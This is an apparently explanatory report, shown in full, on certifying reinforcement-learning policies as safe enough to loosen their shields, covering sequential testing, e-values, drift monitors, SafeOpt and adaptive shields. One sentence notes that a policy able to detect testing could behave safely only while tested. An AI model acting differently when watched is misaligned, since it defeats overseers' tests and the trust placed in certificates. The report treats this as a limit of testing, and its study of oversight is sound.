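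The method starts with the 15% of episodes with the highest scores and uses the labels to test whether at most 25% of them are unsafe, with a 10% chance of error. If this selection passes, the method lowers the cut-off and tests again, stopping at the first failure and keeping the last selection that passed. If even the top 15% fails, it issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

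The method certified the data for only four of fifteen simulated robot tasks, and for none under a stricter limit of 5% unsafe episodes. The trained policies nevertheless stayed within their average cost budgets on twelve tasks, so eight policies were safe by that standard without certified data. In Swimmer, by contrast, where a swimming robot has a speed limit, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Mostly safe training data therefore does not guarantee a safe policy, and a team would still have to test the policy before release.

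Haroon and Fleming also repeated the certification with 2,000 fresh sets of labels for each task and sample size. For every task and sample size, at most 7.8% of repetitions produced a wrong certificate, within the permitted 10%. For a four-legged robot called Ant, however, the method issued a certificate less than 1% of the time, and every one was wrong, the same effect as in the company example.

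They also tested the finished policies. An upper bound on average cost certified ten of the fifteen in every training run, while twelve were within budget. Across test episodes pooled from all the tasks, the estimated chance of going over budget was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated all the data. This figure is an average over tasks, so it cannot certify any one policy. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* avoids pooling results across scenarios and training runs because they do not share a single failure probability.

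*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy decline to make a decision. It considers one-off choices between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. The algorithm finds a group of policies that perform almost equally well on the training data. When these policies disagree, the new policy can abstain and leave the decision to an existing baseline policy. The algorithm tests this combination against the baseline alone on separate data before adopting it.

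The algorithm can test up to five candidates with different tendencies to abstain, dividing the 5% error chance among them. In more than 2,000 repetitions on artificial data, it wrongly approved a policy no more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more samples, it found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 method did. With 500 or fewer, the simpler rule of testing whichever policy had looked best in training did better. Abstaining makes certification easier because the candidate departs from the baseline only where the evidence is fairly clear. But the baseline must remain available, so this approach doesn't suit a team that wants to remove its human supervisor entirely.

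### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate is valid only until the policy changes. Berducci and Grosu warn that a small change in a policy's parameters can affect its performance unexpectedly. A team that wants to keep training can release the certified copy and train a second copy behind the shield. The second copy needs its own test before it replaces the first.

Changes in the surroundings can have just as large an effect. One of the two policies that GS and colleagues certified steers a simulated robot past hazards to a goal. It failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions, but in 38.9% when the team added random noise to its sensors equal to 5% of their range. The rate of safety violations alone rose from 2.1% to 11.2%. Noise of up to 10% in the robot's movements made almost no difference, so it would have been hard to predict which disturbance mattered without testing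 both. Thomas and colleagues similarly warn that the guarantees of their 2015 method are only approximate if the environment changes over time.

The certificate also depends on what the testers count as a failure. GS and colleagues trained an Ant policy that failed to complete its task in only 1.5% of episodes, so it would have passed a test of task completion with a 5% tolerance. But it exceeded the safety budget in 99.8% of episodes. The size of the budget matters too. For the robot that steers to a goal, they calculated failure bounds under nine combinations of small disturbances. The average bound was 3.3% with a cost budget of 100, but 47.5% with a budget of 25, the limit used in training. A test also can't detect a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure, a limit that Thomas and colleagues acknowledge for Seldonian algorithms. And unless the testers set a separate tolerance for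 each, a scratched wall and an injured person count equally toward the failure rate.

A low failure rate per episode can still add up to a lot of harm. A robot that just meets a 1% tolerance will fail about ten times in 1,000 deliveries. For tasks with several stages, the total risk also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task with a series of milestones. Suppose there are four milestones, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is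 no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, and the test does not check this.

A policy that can detect when it is being tested may behave safely during the test and differently afterwards, in which case its certificate would describe only its behaviour under test.

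## Repeated tests, repeated loosening and going back

A certificate's 5% chance of error applies to one test of one policy. A team whose policy fails will usually want to test again, and a constraint with several levels needs a test for each level. After release, the policy or its surroundings may get worse, and someone has to decide whether to restore the constraint.

### Testing until the policy passes

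Suppose a robot fails in just over 1% of episodes, slightly too often for release, and the team restarts the 299-episode test after every failure. The robot is certain to pass eventually, just as it would eventually meet a performance threshold in a lucky window of episodes, so the real chance of wrongly approving it is 100%. Passing takes about 1,900 episodes on average, or about 21,000 for a robot that fails twice as often.

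Keeping the earlier episodes in the count slows the problem but does not remove it. A single test with a 5% error chance can allow zero failures in 299 episodes, one in 473 or two in 628. If the team applies these limits in turn to one growing record, a policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three checks, and each further check raises that chance.

Statisticians call this optional stopping. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated its effect on trials that compare two equally good treatments, with a 5% error chance at each look:

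| Looks at the data | Chance of finding a difference that does not exist |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The mistake is common. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end. Of the 38 with a response about stopping rules, 22 had none. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error in software for verifying systems whose transition probabilities are unknown. Most of the published methods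 it reviews allow the full error probability at every check, which invalidates their proofs.

### Dividing the error among planned looks

One fix is to use a stricter test at each look, so that the chance of an error at any look stays within 5%. With five looks, a 1% chance of error at each keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. But this is stricter than necessary when every look includes the data from earlier looks, because a lucky result at one look often carries over to the next. Pocock's rule therefore allows a 1.58% chance of error at each of five equally spaced looks, or 1.06% at each of ten.

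The O'Brien–Fleming rule is very strict at first and relaxes later. Let z be the difference between two treatments divided by its standard error. With K equally spaced looks, the rule stops the trial at look k if

z ≥ c × √(K/k)

as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains. For five looks, c is 2.04. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare this rule with Pocock's and with one known as Peto's. The table gives the largest p-value that stops the trial at each look. The p-value is the chance that equally good treatments would differ at least this much.

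| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 5% | 4.1% |

Pocock applied his rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would have counted as significant in a trial with a single look. He judged the result interesting but inconclusive under the rule for five looks.

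A team deciding on release has reason to prefer the O'Brien–Fleming pattern because it makes release after a few episodes almost impossible, yet its final test is hardly stricter than a single test would be.

These rules fix the number and spacing of the looks. The Lan–DeMets method instead uses a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% the team may have used once it has collected a given share of the planned data. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* notes that the number and timing of looks then need not be fixed in advance, though the results so far must not influence the timing. In a Brazilian stroke trial that Ciolino and colleagues describe, investigators planned looks after 25%, 50% and 75% of patients had completed follow-up. At the first look, with data from 174 of 690 planned patients, the p-value was 0.4%, below the limit of 1.25%, and they stopped enrolling patients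 because the treatment worked.

Suppose the team in the running example plans at most 1,000 test episodes and allocates its 5% error allowance in proportion to the episodes completed. By episode 500 it may have used up to 2.5%. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 0.7% chance of no failures in 500 episodes and a 4.0% chance of at most one, so the team may release the policy at that point only if it has had no failures. At episode 1,000 the team may permit four failures, for a total error chance of 3.2%, but permitting five would raise the total above 5%. If a broken test rig delays the first look to episode 600, the allowance at that look rises to 3%, which is enough to permit one failure.

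### Evidence that allows constant checking

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes teams monitoring deployed AI agents by watching a dashboard and releasing the system when the number looks good enough. A team that works this way needs a confidence sequence instead of planned looks. A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals that stays valid however often the team looks and whenever it stops. With probability at least 1 − α, every interval in the series contains the true value.

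The simplest confidence sequence divides the error among infinitely many looks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the nth look an error chance of

αₙ = 6α / (π²n²)

These amounts add up to α. With α = 5%, the first look gets 3% and the hundredth gets 0.0003%. If the team applies this division to the formula for clean episodes, certifying a 1% tolerance takes about 1,840 episodes even with a perfect record, six times as many as with a single test.

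A more efficient method treats the test as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every episode that the robot is safer than the tolerance. The team wants to rule out a failure rate of at least 1%, and the gambler bets on a rate of 0.2%. After each episode, the gambler's money is multiplied by the probability of the outcome at 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%:

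- clean episode: 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008
- failure: 0.002/0.01, or 0.2

If the robot's true failure rate is 1%, the bet is fair, since the average factor is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. Ramdas and colleagues note that this ratio makes the money grow as fast as possible when the true rate is 0.2%. Abraham Wald proposed a test of this kind in 1945, and factories used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

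The gambler's money measures the evidence against a failure rate of 1% or more. Mathematicians call such a process a test martingale if it starts at 1, never becomes negative and stays the same on average at each step. If it may also fall on average, it is a test supermartingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that for either kind of process E,

Pr(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses the optional stopping theorem to show that no rule for quitting can raise the expected final amount above 1. If the gambler has a probability q of reaching 20, the expected final amount is at least 20q. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%.

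The team can therefore check after every episode and release the policy as soon as the evidence reaches 20. With a perfect record this takes

ln(20) / ln(0.998/0.99) = 372.2

or 373 episodes, compared with 299 in a single test. A failure divides the evidence by five, and the robot needs about 200 more clean episodes to make up for it.

A policy with a true failure rate of 0.2% passes after about 620 episodes on average. The fast learner frozen at episode 4,000, which fails 0.37% of the time, takes about 1,400. The evidence for a policy that fails in 0.5% of episodes tends to shrink slightly, so that policy may take a very long time to pass even though its failure rate is half the tolerance. Betting on 0.5% instead raises the minimum to 595 episodes without a failure, but the fast learner then passes after about 1,200 and the 0.5% policy after about 1,900. The team can also split the stake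 between the two bets and use the total. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) averages several bet sizes in this way.

Borderline policies are difficult to test under any betting scheme. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, study when developers can stop looking for new kinds of failure. They prove that any valid stopping rule can take arbitrarily long when the remaining risk is only just below the threshold.

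Betting is nevertheless much more efficient than simple error division. In Asiaee's experiments, which checked explanations of how neural networks work, it reduced the resources needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30. Kueffner and colleagues replaced the flawed checks with confidence sequences and redesigned the rest of the procedure. Their software needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

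Ville's inequality requires the bet to be fair or unfavourable at every episode, given everything that has happened before, so an average failure rate of 1% is not enough. Suppose a robot always fails on a wet floor and never on a dry one, and the floor is wet on one day in 100. Its average failure rate is 1%, but a test that runs on a single day has a 99% chance of certifying it. The betting rule must also be set before the test. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality does not by itself authorise changing the later experiment or the test martingale.

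### When the policy keeps learning

A team might run this test during training to save time, with each episode coming from a slightly different policy. If every policy so far had a failure rate of at least 1%, the evidence would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence only that some policy had a failure rate below 1%, and the current policy may fail more often than that.

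Suppose good versions of the robot have brought the evidence to 15, and then a bad update raises the failure rate to 5%. The robot needs only 36 more clean episodes in a row to reach 20, and it has a 16% chance of completing them. If it does, the team would release a policy with five times the permitted failure rate because of its predecessors' record.

Li and colleagues call it "hopeless" to certify the next episode if the failure probability can change arbitrarily between episodes. Their method works because the probability of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers discover more kinds, so an upper bound on past risk also bounds future risk. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that once a threshold becomes safe, it stays safe for the rest of that period. These assumptions may not hold for a policy in training, because an update can damage it.

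Trakas and colleagues allow the risk to rise only by a known amount. Their simulated robot drives through a maze behind a safety filter that keeps a margin for errors in its model of the robot's movement. A smaller margin lets the robot drive faster. The program tests several margins at once while the robot drives, and a certificate shows that the risk of an error larger than the margin was below 25% at some point in the past. The program then calculates how much that risk could have risen since, based on changes in the robot's position, speed and surroundings. It uses the margin only while the total stays within 30%, and otherwise returns to a margin known to be safe.

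The robot took 54.4 seconds to complete the maze with the full margin and 51.3 seconds with the most refined version of this method, which never exceeded the 30% limit. A method that controlled only the long-run average was about as fast, at 51.2 seconds, but exceeded the limit at some point in 65.5% of runs. The guarantee depends on reliable bounds on how quickly the risk can change. Teams that update a neural network rarely have such bounds, so they should freeze each version they want to certify.

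### Sharing the error among several steps

Suppose the team loosens the shield in five steps and tests a frozen policy before each one, with a 5% error chance per test. If the policy is just over the tolerance every time, the chance of at least one wrongful release is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. To keep the total at 5%, the team can allow only a 1% error chance per test, which raises the number of clean episodes needed per step from 299 to 459 and the minimum for the whole programme from 1,495 to 2,295. With the betting test, the evidence has to reach 100 at each step, which takes 573 clean episodes per step.

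Retries count as tests too. If the policy fails at the third step and the team trains it further and tests it again, the programme has six tests instead of five. A team that can't predict the number of attempts can use Asiaee's division, with n counting attempts instead of looks:

| Attempt | Permitted error | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 567 |
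| 5 | 0.12% | 668 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 806 |

The number of episodes required grows slowly with each attempt, so even the tenth needs less than three times as many as a single test. Trakas and colleagues use a similar division for the new tests that their program keeps starting.

The team can keep the full 5% for every step if it agrees to stop loosening for good after the first failed test. A wrongful release can then happen only if the first unsafe policy passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Haroon and Fleming's method for certifying training data uses this principle. But this agreement is hard to keep when good policies often fail. The fast learner at episode 4,000 passes the 299-episode test one time in three, so it would have only a 0.4% chance of passing five in a row.

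Each test also needs fresh episodes. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions that stayed the same in every round. The final score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

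### Small losses that add up

Some teams compare each new version of a system with the version in use instead of with a fixed tolerance. The failure rate can then rise with each update, even without sampling error. Suppose a team accepts any new version whose failure rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above that of the version in use. A robot that starts at 0.5% can reach 1.5% in five updates, although every update passes. If the team compares each version with the first one instead, the failure rate can't exceed 0.7%.

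Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, analyse this problem for language models that improve by rewriting their own prompts. They measure a score in each of several categories of task. Their rule accepts a new version if its average score beats the current version's by a set margin and no category falls more than a tolerance η below a reference level, the anchor. They compare three anchors:

- the current version's score
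- the starting version's score
- the best score that any accepted version has reached in that category

If the anchor is the current version, a category can lose η at every update, or kη over k updates. If the anchor is the starting version, the total loss is at most η + 2ε after any number of updates, where ε is the largest error in any measured score. The 2ε allows for error in both the starting score and the new one. If the anchor is the best score so far, the same limit applies to the loss from the best level reached.

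In a worked example with exact scores and η = 0.02, one category's score first rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Each of the next 25 updates would lower it by 0.019 while raising another category's score by more. The current-version anchor accepts all 25, leaving the first category at 0.325. The starting-version anchor accepts 16, leaving it at 0.496, and the best-score anchor accepts one, leaving it at 0.781.

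Hamm and Zhang then ran the rules on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which edited a prompt for six kinds of mathematics problem. They counted a category as lost if its score fell more than 0.2 below its starting value under any prompt the system used along the way. This happened in 13 of 30 runs under two rules that used only the average score, and in none of 30 with the starting-version or best-score anchor. In one of the 13 runs, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits repaired the damage in all 13, so a test of the final prompt alone would have missed it.

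The experiment supports checking every category, but it does not show that the choice of anchor matters. The current-version anchor also lost no category in its 15 runs, but each run had only about four accepted edits, too few for losses to build up. The evidence that losses build up comes from the mathematics and from longer simulations. In simulations where improvements in one category often harmed another, the current-version anchor lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, while the other two anchors did so in under 1%.

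These results concern prompt edits, and training a network's weights could produce larger or less predictable changes. The mathematical guarantee applies however a new version is produced, but it covers only the measured categories and needs a lot of data. In simulations with 100 fresh test items per category, a margin large enough for the full guarantee let through only one edit in 18,000 runs. The anchors also reduced the gains in the language-model experiment, where the average score rose by 0.44 when the system kept every apparent improvement, by 0.37 with the starting-version anchor and by 0.34 with the best-score anchor.

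A release test with a fixed 1% limit on the failure rate prevents repeated small increases from pushing the rate above 1%. It would still let a policy's failure rate rise from 0.2% to 0.9% over several updates. A team that wants to keep the lower rate can add the best failure rate so far as a second limit.

### Putting the constraint back

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the evidence has to cross its threshold only once, and the certificate then remains in force even if the policy starts failing. In a test of the software, a certificate remained in force through 340 consecutive failures. The team therefore needs a separate monitor after release, with its own rule for reinstating the constraint.

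The betting method also works in this direction. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a controller that bets against the assumption that nothing has changed and raises an alarm when its winnings cross a threshold. For the robot, the monitor can bet on a failure rate of 5% against the permitted 1%. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 5, and each clean episode multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

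A long clean record makes this simple version useless. After 1,000 clean episodes the evidence is so small that the robot would have to fail 28 times in a row to bring it to 20. Li and colleagues solve a similar problem by spreading the stake over bets that start at different times. A cruder solution, which factories use in quality control, is never to let the evidence fall below 1. Ville's inequality then no longer limits the chance of a false alarm, and every policy that can fail will trigger one eventually. The team has to look at how often that happens. With an alarm at 20, and evidence of 1 when the period begins, the averages are:

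| True failure rate | Episodes until the alarm | Failures until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 36,000 | 72 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 25 |
| 1% | 1,130 | 11 |
| 2% | 280 | 6 |
| 5% | 63 | 3 |
| 10% | 26 | 3 |

The monitor detects a large deterioration after about three failures. A rise to 2% takes longer to detect, and the robot does more harm in total before then, even though each episode is less dangerous.

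As with score thresholds, a team should need much weaker evidence to reinstate a constraint than to release it. Some clinical trials similarly set a lower statistical limit for harm than for benefit. In *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, the limit for harm after a quarter of the patients have enrolled is a z-score of 2.37, which chance alone would exceed about once in 110 trials. The limit for benefit at that point is 4.33, which chance would exceed about once in 130,000. After a single severe event, such as an injury, a team should reinstate the constraint without waiting for statistical evidence.

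Late results and the time needed to reinstate a constraint add to the delay from detection. Pocock notes that tumours can take weeks to respond to treatment, so more patients enter a trial before anyone can evaluate the earlier ones. Suppose 100 robots with the same policy make a total of 2,000 deliveries a day, and a software fault raises the failure rate to 5%. If every result reaches the monitor at once, it raises the alarm after about three failures, within an hour if the robots work around the clock. If the robots upload their results once a day, there can be 100 failures before the monitor has any data. If the company then needs two days to bring its operators back, it can expect another 200 failures unless it stops the robots. A team should therefore stay ready to reinstate the constraint and shorten the reporting delay before it works on a more sensitive test.

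The team can sometimes get a warning before any harm occurs by letting the shield's software record each episode in which it would have intervened, without letting it block actions. The monitor can then apply the same betting rule to those episodes, replacing the 1% with their normal share of all episodes.

When the alarm sounds, the safest response is to return at once to the last level known to be safe, because the monitor does not show which situations have become dangerous. Trakas and colleagues' controller does this. A second release needs a new test, which counts as another attempt. If the first release used the first row of the table of attempts, the second needs 486 clean episodes instead of 348.

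## Loosening only in the situations that have been tested

A delivery robot may be ready to drive without its shield in a wide corridor long before it is ready to do so in a crowded lobby. The team can account for this difference by loosening the constraint piece by piece rather than all at once, adding states or actions to the permitted set as it gathers evidence about them.

Testing each situation separately would be slow. Suppose the robot works in ten rooms, and the team accepts a 5% chance of wrongly releasing it in any of them. Splitting that 5% evenly allows a 0.5% chance of error per room, which requires 528 clean episodes in each, or 5,280 in all. A single test of the whole policy requires 299. To save data, researchers count a test in one situation as evidence about similar situations, which requires an assumption about how alike they are.

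### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning the settings of a machine or a medical treatment. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), and each trial gives a noisy measurement of that score. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. SafeOpt tries to find a high-scoring setting without trying an unsafe one.

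People have to supply at least one setting that they know to be safe, and a limit L on how steeply the score can change. If two settings are a distance d apart, their scores may differ by at most L × d. SafeOpt also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every setting from the trials so far. The prediction has a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them. The confidence interval for f(x) is

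μ(x) ± b × σ(x)

with b large enough that all the intervals are correct in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Each round has four steps:

1. Update the intervals with the latest measurement. An interval may narrow but never widen.
2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h, where ℓ(x) is the lower end of the interval at x.
3. List the safe settings that might have the best score, and those where a good result could add new settings to the set.
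4. Try the listed setting with the widest interval.

Suppose a team uses the rule in step 2 to raise a robot's speed limit. The safety score is the gap left when the robot brakes for an obstacle, and this gap must be at least 20 cm. (The original SafeOpt uses one score for both safety and performance, but later versions separate them.) Engineers calculate that the gap changes by at most 5 cm for every 0.1 m/s change in speed. After some trials at 1.0 m/s, the known safe speed, the model predicts a gap of 45 cm with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. If b = 2, the lower bound is 40 cm. That is 20 cm above the minimum, enough for four steps of 0.1 m/s, so the robot may now try speeds up to 1.4 m/s.

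Trials at 1.4 m/s give a lower bound of 28 cm on the gap, which is enough to allow 1.5 m/s. At 1.5 m/s the interval runs from 23 to 26 cm. The robot may not yet try 1.6 m/s, because that requires a lower bound of 25 cm. But the true gap at 1.5 m/s could be at least 25 cm, so SafeOpt keeps testing at that speed. If the upper bound drops below 25 cm, the expansion ends there, even if 1.6 m/s is safe.

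Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting close to the best it can reach through safe steps. They tested it on 100 random functions that matched its assumptions, with 100 starting points each, and it very rarely tried an unsafe setting. They also used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a poor choice of electrodes can be painful. SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set, whereas a standard algorithm with no safety threshold soon chose unsafe configurations.

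The guarantee applies to the underlying score f(x), not the outcome of each trial. If the braking gap itself varies from run to run, a speed with a safe average can still cause an occasional collision.

### Choosing the width of the intervals

The proof requires very wide intervals. Sui and colleagues set

b² = 2B + 300γ × log³(t/δ)

where B limits the complexity of the function, γ measures how much t trials can reveal about it, and log³ is the cube of the logarithm. Even if B is close to zero and γ is 1, b is about 90 in the first round when δ is 5%. The interval at 1.0 m/s would then be 45 cm plus or minus 225 cm, and the robot would need a very large number of further trials at that speed before it could go faster.

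Programmers have therefore replaced b with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with b = 2 and a correct limit on its slope. SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs.

Newer formulas give much smaller values of b, but they still require an upper limit on the function's complexity, measured by its RKHS norm. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a limit makes the algorithm overcautious and too low a limit can make it unsafe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine.

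Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose which setting to try. For safety, it relies on the slope limit L and a maximum measurement error E. If a trial at x gives the measurement y, f(x) is at least y − E, and a neighbour x′ is safe if

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

With E = 3 cm, one measurement of 45 cm at 1.0 m/s again permits speeds up to 1.4 m/s. Engineers can sometimes get L from physics or an accurate simulator, but they can't safely find it by experiment, because every trial would already have to be safe.

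SafeOpt and LoSBO work through a list of possible combinations of settings, which becomes too long when there are many settings to tune. Ten levels for each of six settings make a million combinations, and a neural network can have millions of weights. For learned policies, researchers usually expand the set of permitted states and actions instead.

### Shields that learn the probabilities

The shields of Pranger and Könighofer require the probability of every transition from one state to another. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers know only which transitions are possible. Their program counts how often each transition occurs during training and calculates an interval for its probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it builds a new shield from these intervals, assuming the worst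 value in each. If an action's risk is estimated at 10–30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks the action. If more data narrows the range to 12–18%, the next shield permits it.

But a blocked action produces no data, so its interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it even if it is safe. To avoid this, the program ignores the shield on 5% of steps, or five times in an average episode of 100 steps, and picks any action at random. When the researchers limited the random choices to permitted actions, learners stopped exploring once they had an acceptable route, and in two of the five test tasks they missed better ones.

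The team repeated each experiment 100 times, with a risk limit of 5% over the next 100 steps. In one task, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. Without a shield, the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it took the safe road and never failed, but its reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1. In another task, the learner must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The failure rate was 99.2% without a shield and 3.9% with the adaptive shield, about the same as with a shield built from the true probabilities (4.5%). But learners with the true probabilities earned more than twice as much reward as those with the adaptive shield.

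In a task where two aircraft must avoid each other, the policy failed in 8.3% of episodes despite the 5% limit. When no action meets the limit, the shield permits the ones that look safest, and familiar actions look safer because their intervals are narrower. The shield therefore kept learners on the first route they had explored, even when a safer one may have existed. Updating the shield more often raised the failure rate, which was 12.9% with an update every 250 episodes and 7.0% with one every 2,000.

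*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to predict a robot's movements. A shield permits an action if a simple backup controller could then return the robot to a known safe region, allowing for the uncertainty of the prediction. As the model improves, the robot can go farther from that region. By the end of training, the shielded learner was safe in all ten test tasks, with five runs of each. It violated the limits early in training because the model's uncertainty estimates were still poor. On a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never had control.

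The learned policies also remained unsafe without the shield, so a team that wants to remove the shield entirely still has to test the policy without it.

### Testing a larger safe set on fresh data

A program that searches its data for the largest set of safe states may choose one that looks safe by luck. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, prevent this by testing each proposed set on separate data, much as Thomas and colleagues do for policies:

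1. The learner trains behind the current shield. From all the training data so far, the program proposes a new safe set, from which the learner should be able to stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. The program collects fresh data from new starting positions. The way it collects them must not depend on the learner or on the proposed set.
3. Using only the fresh data, it calculates a cautious estimate of the chance of staying inside. It accepts the new set if the estimate is at least 1 − ε from every state in it, and otherwise keeps the old shield.

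The chance of wrongly accepting a set is at most 1 − η, where η is the confidence level the team chooses. This limit applies to a single update, so a team making several updates has to divide the permitted error among them.

A certificate for a policy no longer applies when the policy changes, but a certified shield can stay in use while the learner trains, because it checks whatever action the policy proposes. The permitted risk can still add up. If N is 1 and ε is 1%, a robot that takes 100 steps has up to a 63% chance of leaving the safe set at some point.

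The researchers tried their shield on a version of Mountain Car, the valley task that Thomas and colleagues used, with limits on the car's position and speed. They trained two learning algorithms 30 times each, with and without the shield. With the shield, the number of runs without a violation rose from 9 to 30 for both algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm but fell from 23 to 20 for the other, probably because the shield restricted the wide swings that the car needs to build up speed.

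Thirty runs without a violation are compatible with violations in up to 9.5% of runs, at 95% confidence. The researchers also tuned the width of the confidence bounds instead of deriving it from η. They compared the shield only with no shield, so the experiment does not show how much the separate test contributed.

### Filters that respond to the policy's confidence

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, loosen a filter from moment to moment. Their simulated racing car has a policy that steers from laser scans of the track. The filter calculates the clearance h that the car would keep from the walls if it braked now, and limits how fast this can shrink:

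h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

A clearance of 1 metre may shrink to 0.92 metres in one step if γ is 0.08, or to 0.45 metres if γ is 0.55. The program sets γ between these values according to how familiar the current scan is. A second network, trained on the policy's own scans, measures familiarity by compressing each new scan and reconstructing it. A large reconstruction error means the scan is unlike those in training, so the program lowers γ.

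The policy had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand bends, and the tests used tracks with sharp corners in both directions. The filter's model assumed normal grip. In half the tests, the researchers made the track slippery without changing the model. Each method drove 60 laps in each condition:

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Average lap, normal grip | Crashes, slippery track | Average lap, slippery track |
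|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none completed |
| Strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Loose (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The confidence-based filter was as safe as the strict one on the slippery track and slightly faster than either fixed filter in both conditions. But the confidence signal cannot detect a loss of grip, because a laser scan looks the same on a wet track. Confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those happened to be the places where poor grip was most dangerous. On a slippery track with familiar corners, confidence would stay high and the filter would stay loose when the car needed more margin. Borquez and Fisac state that when the filter's assumptions don't hold, the method helps only if confidence is low where the model is wrong.

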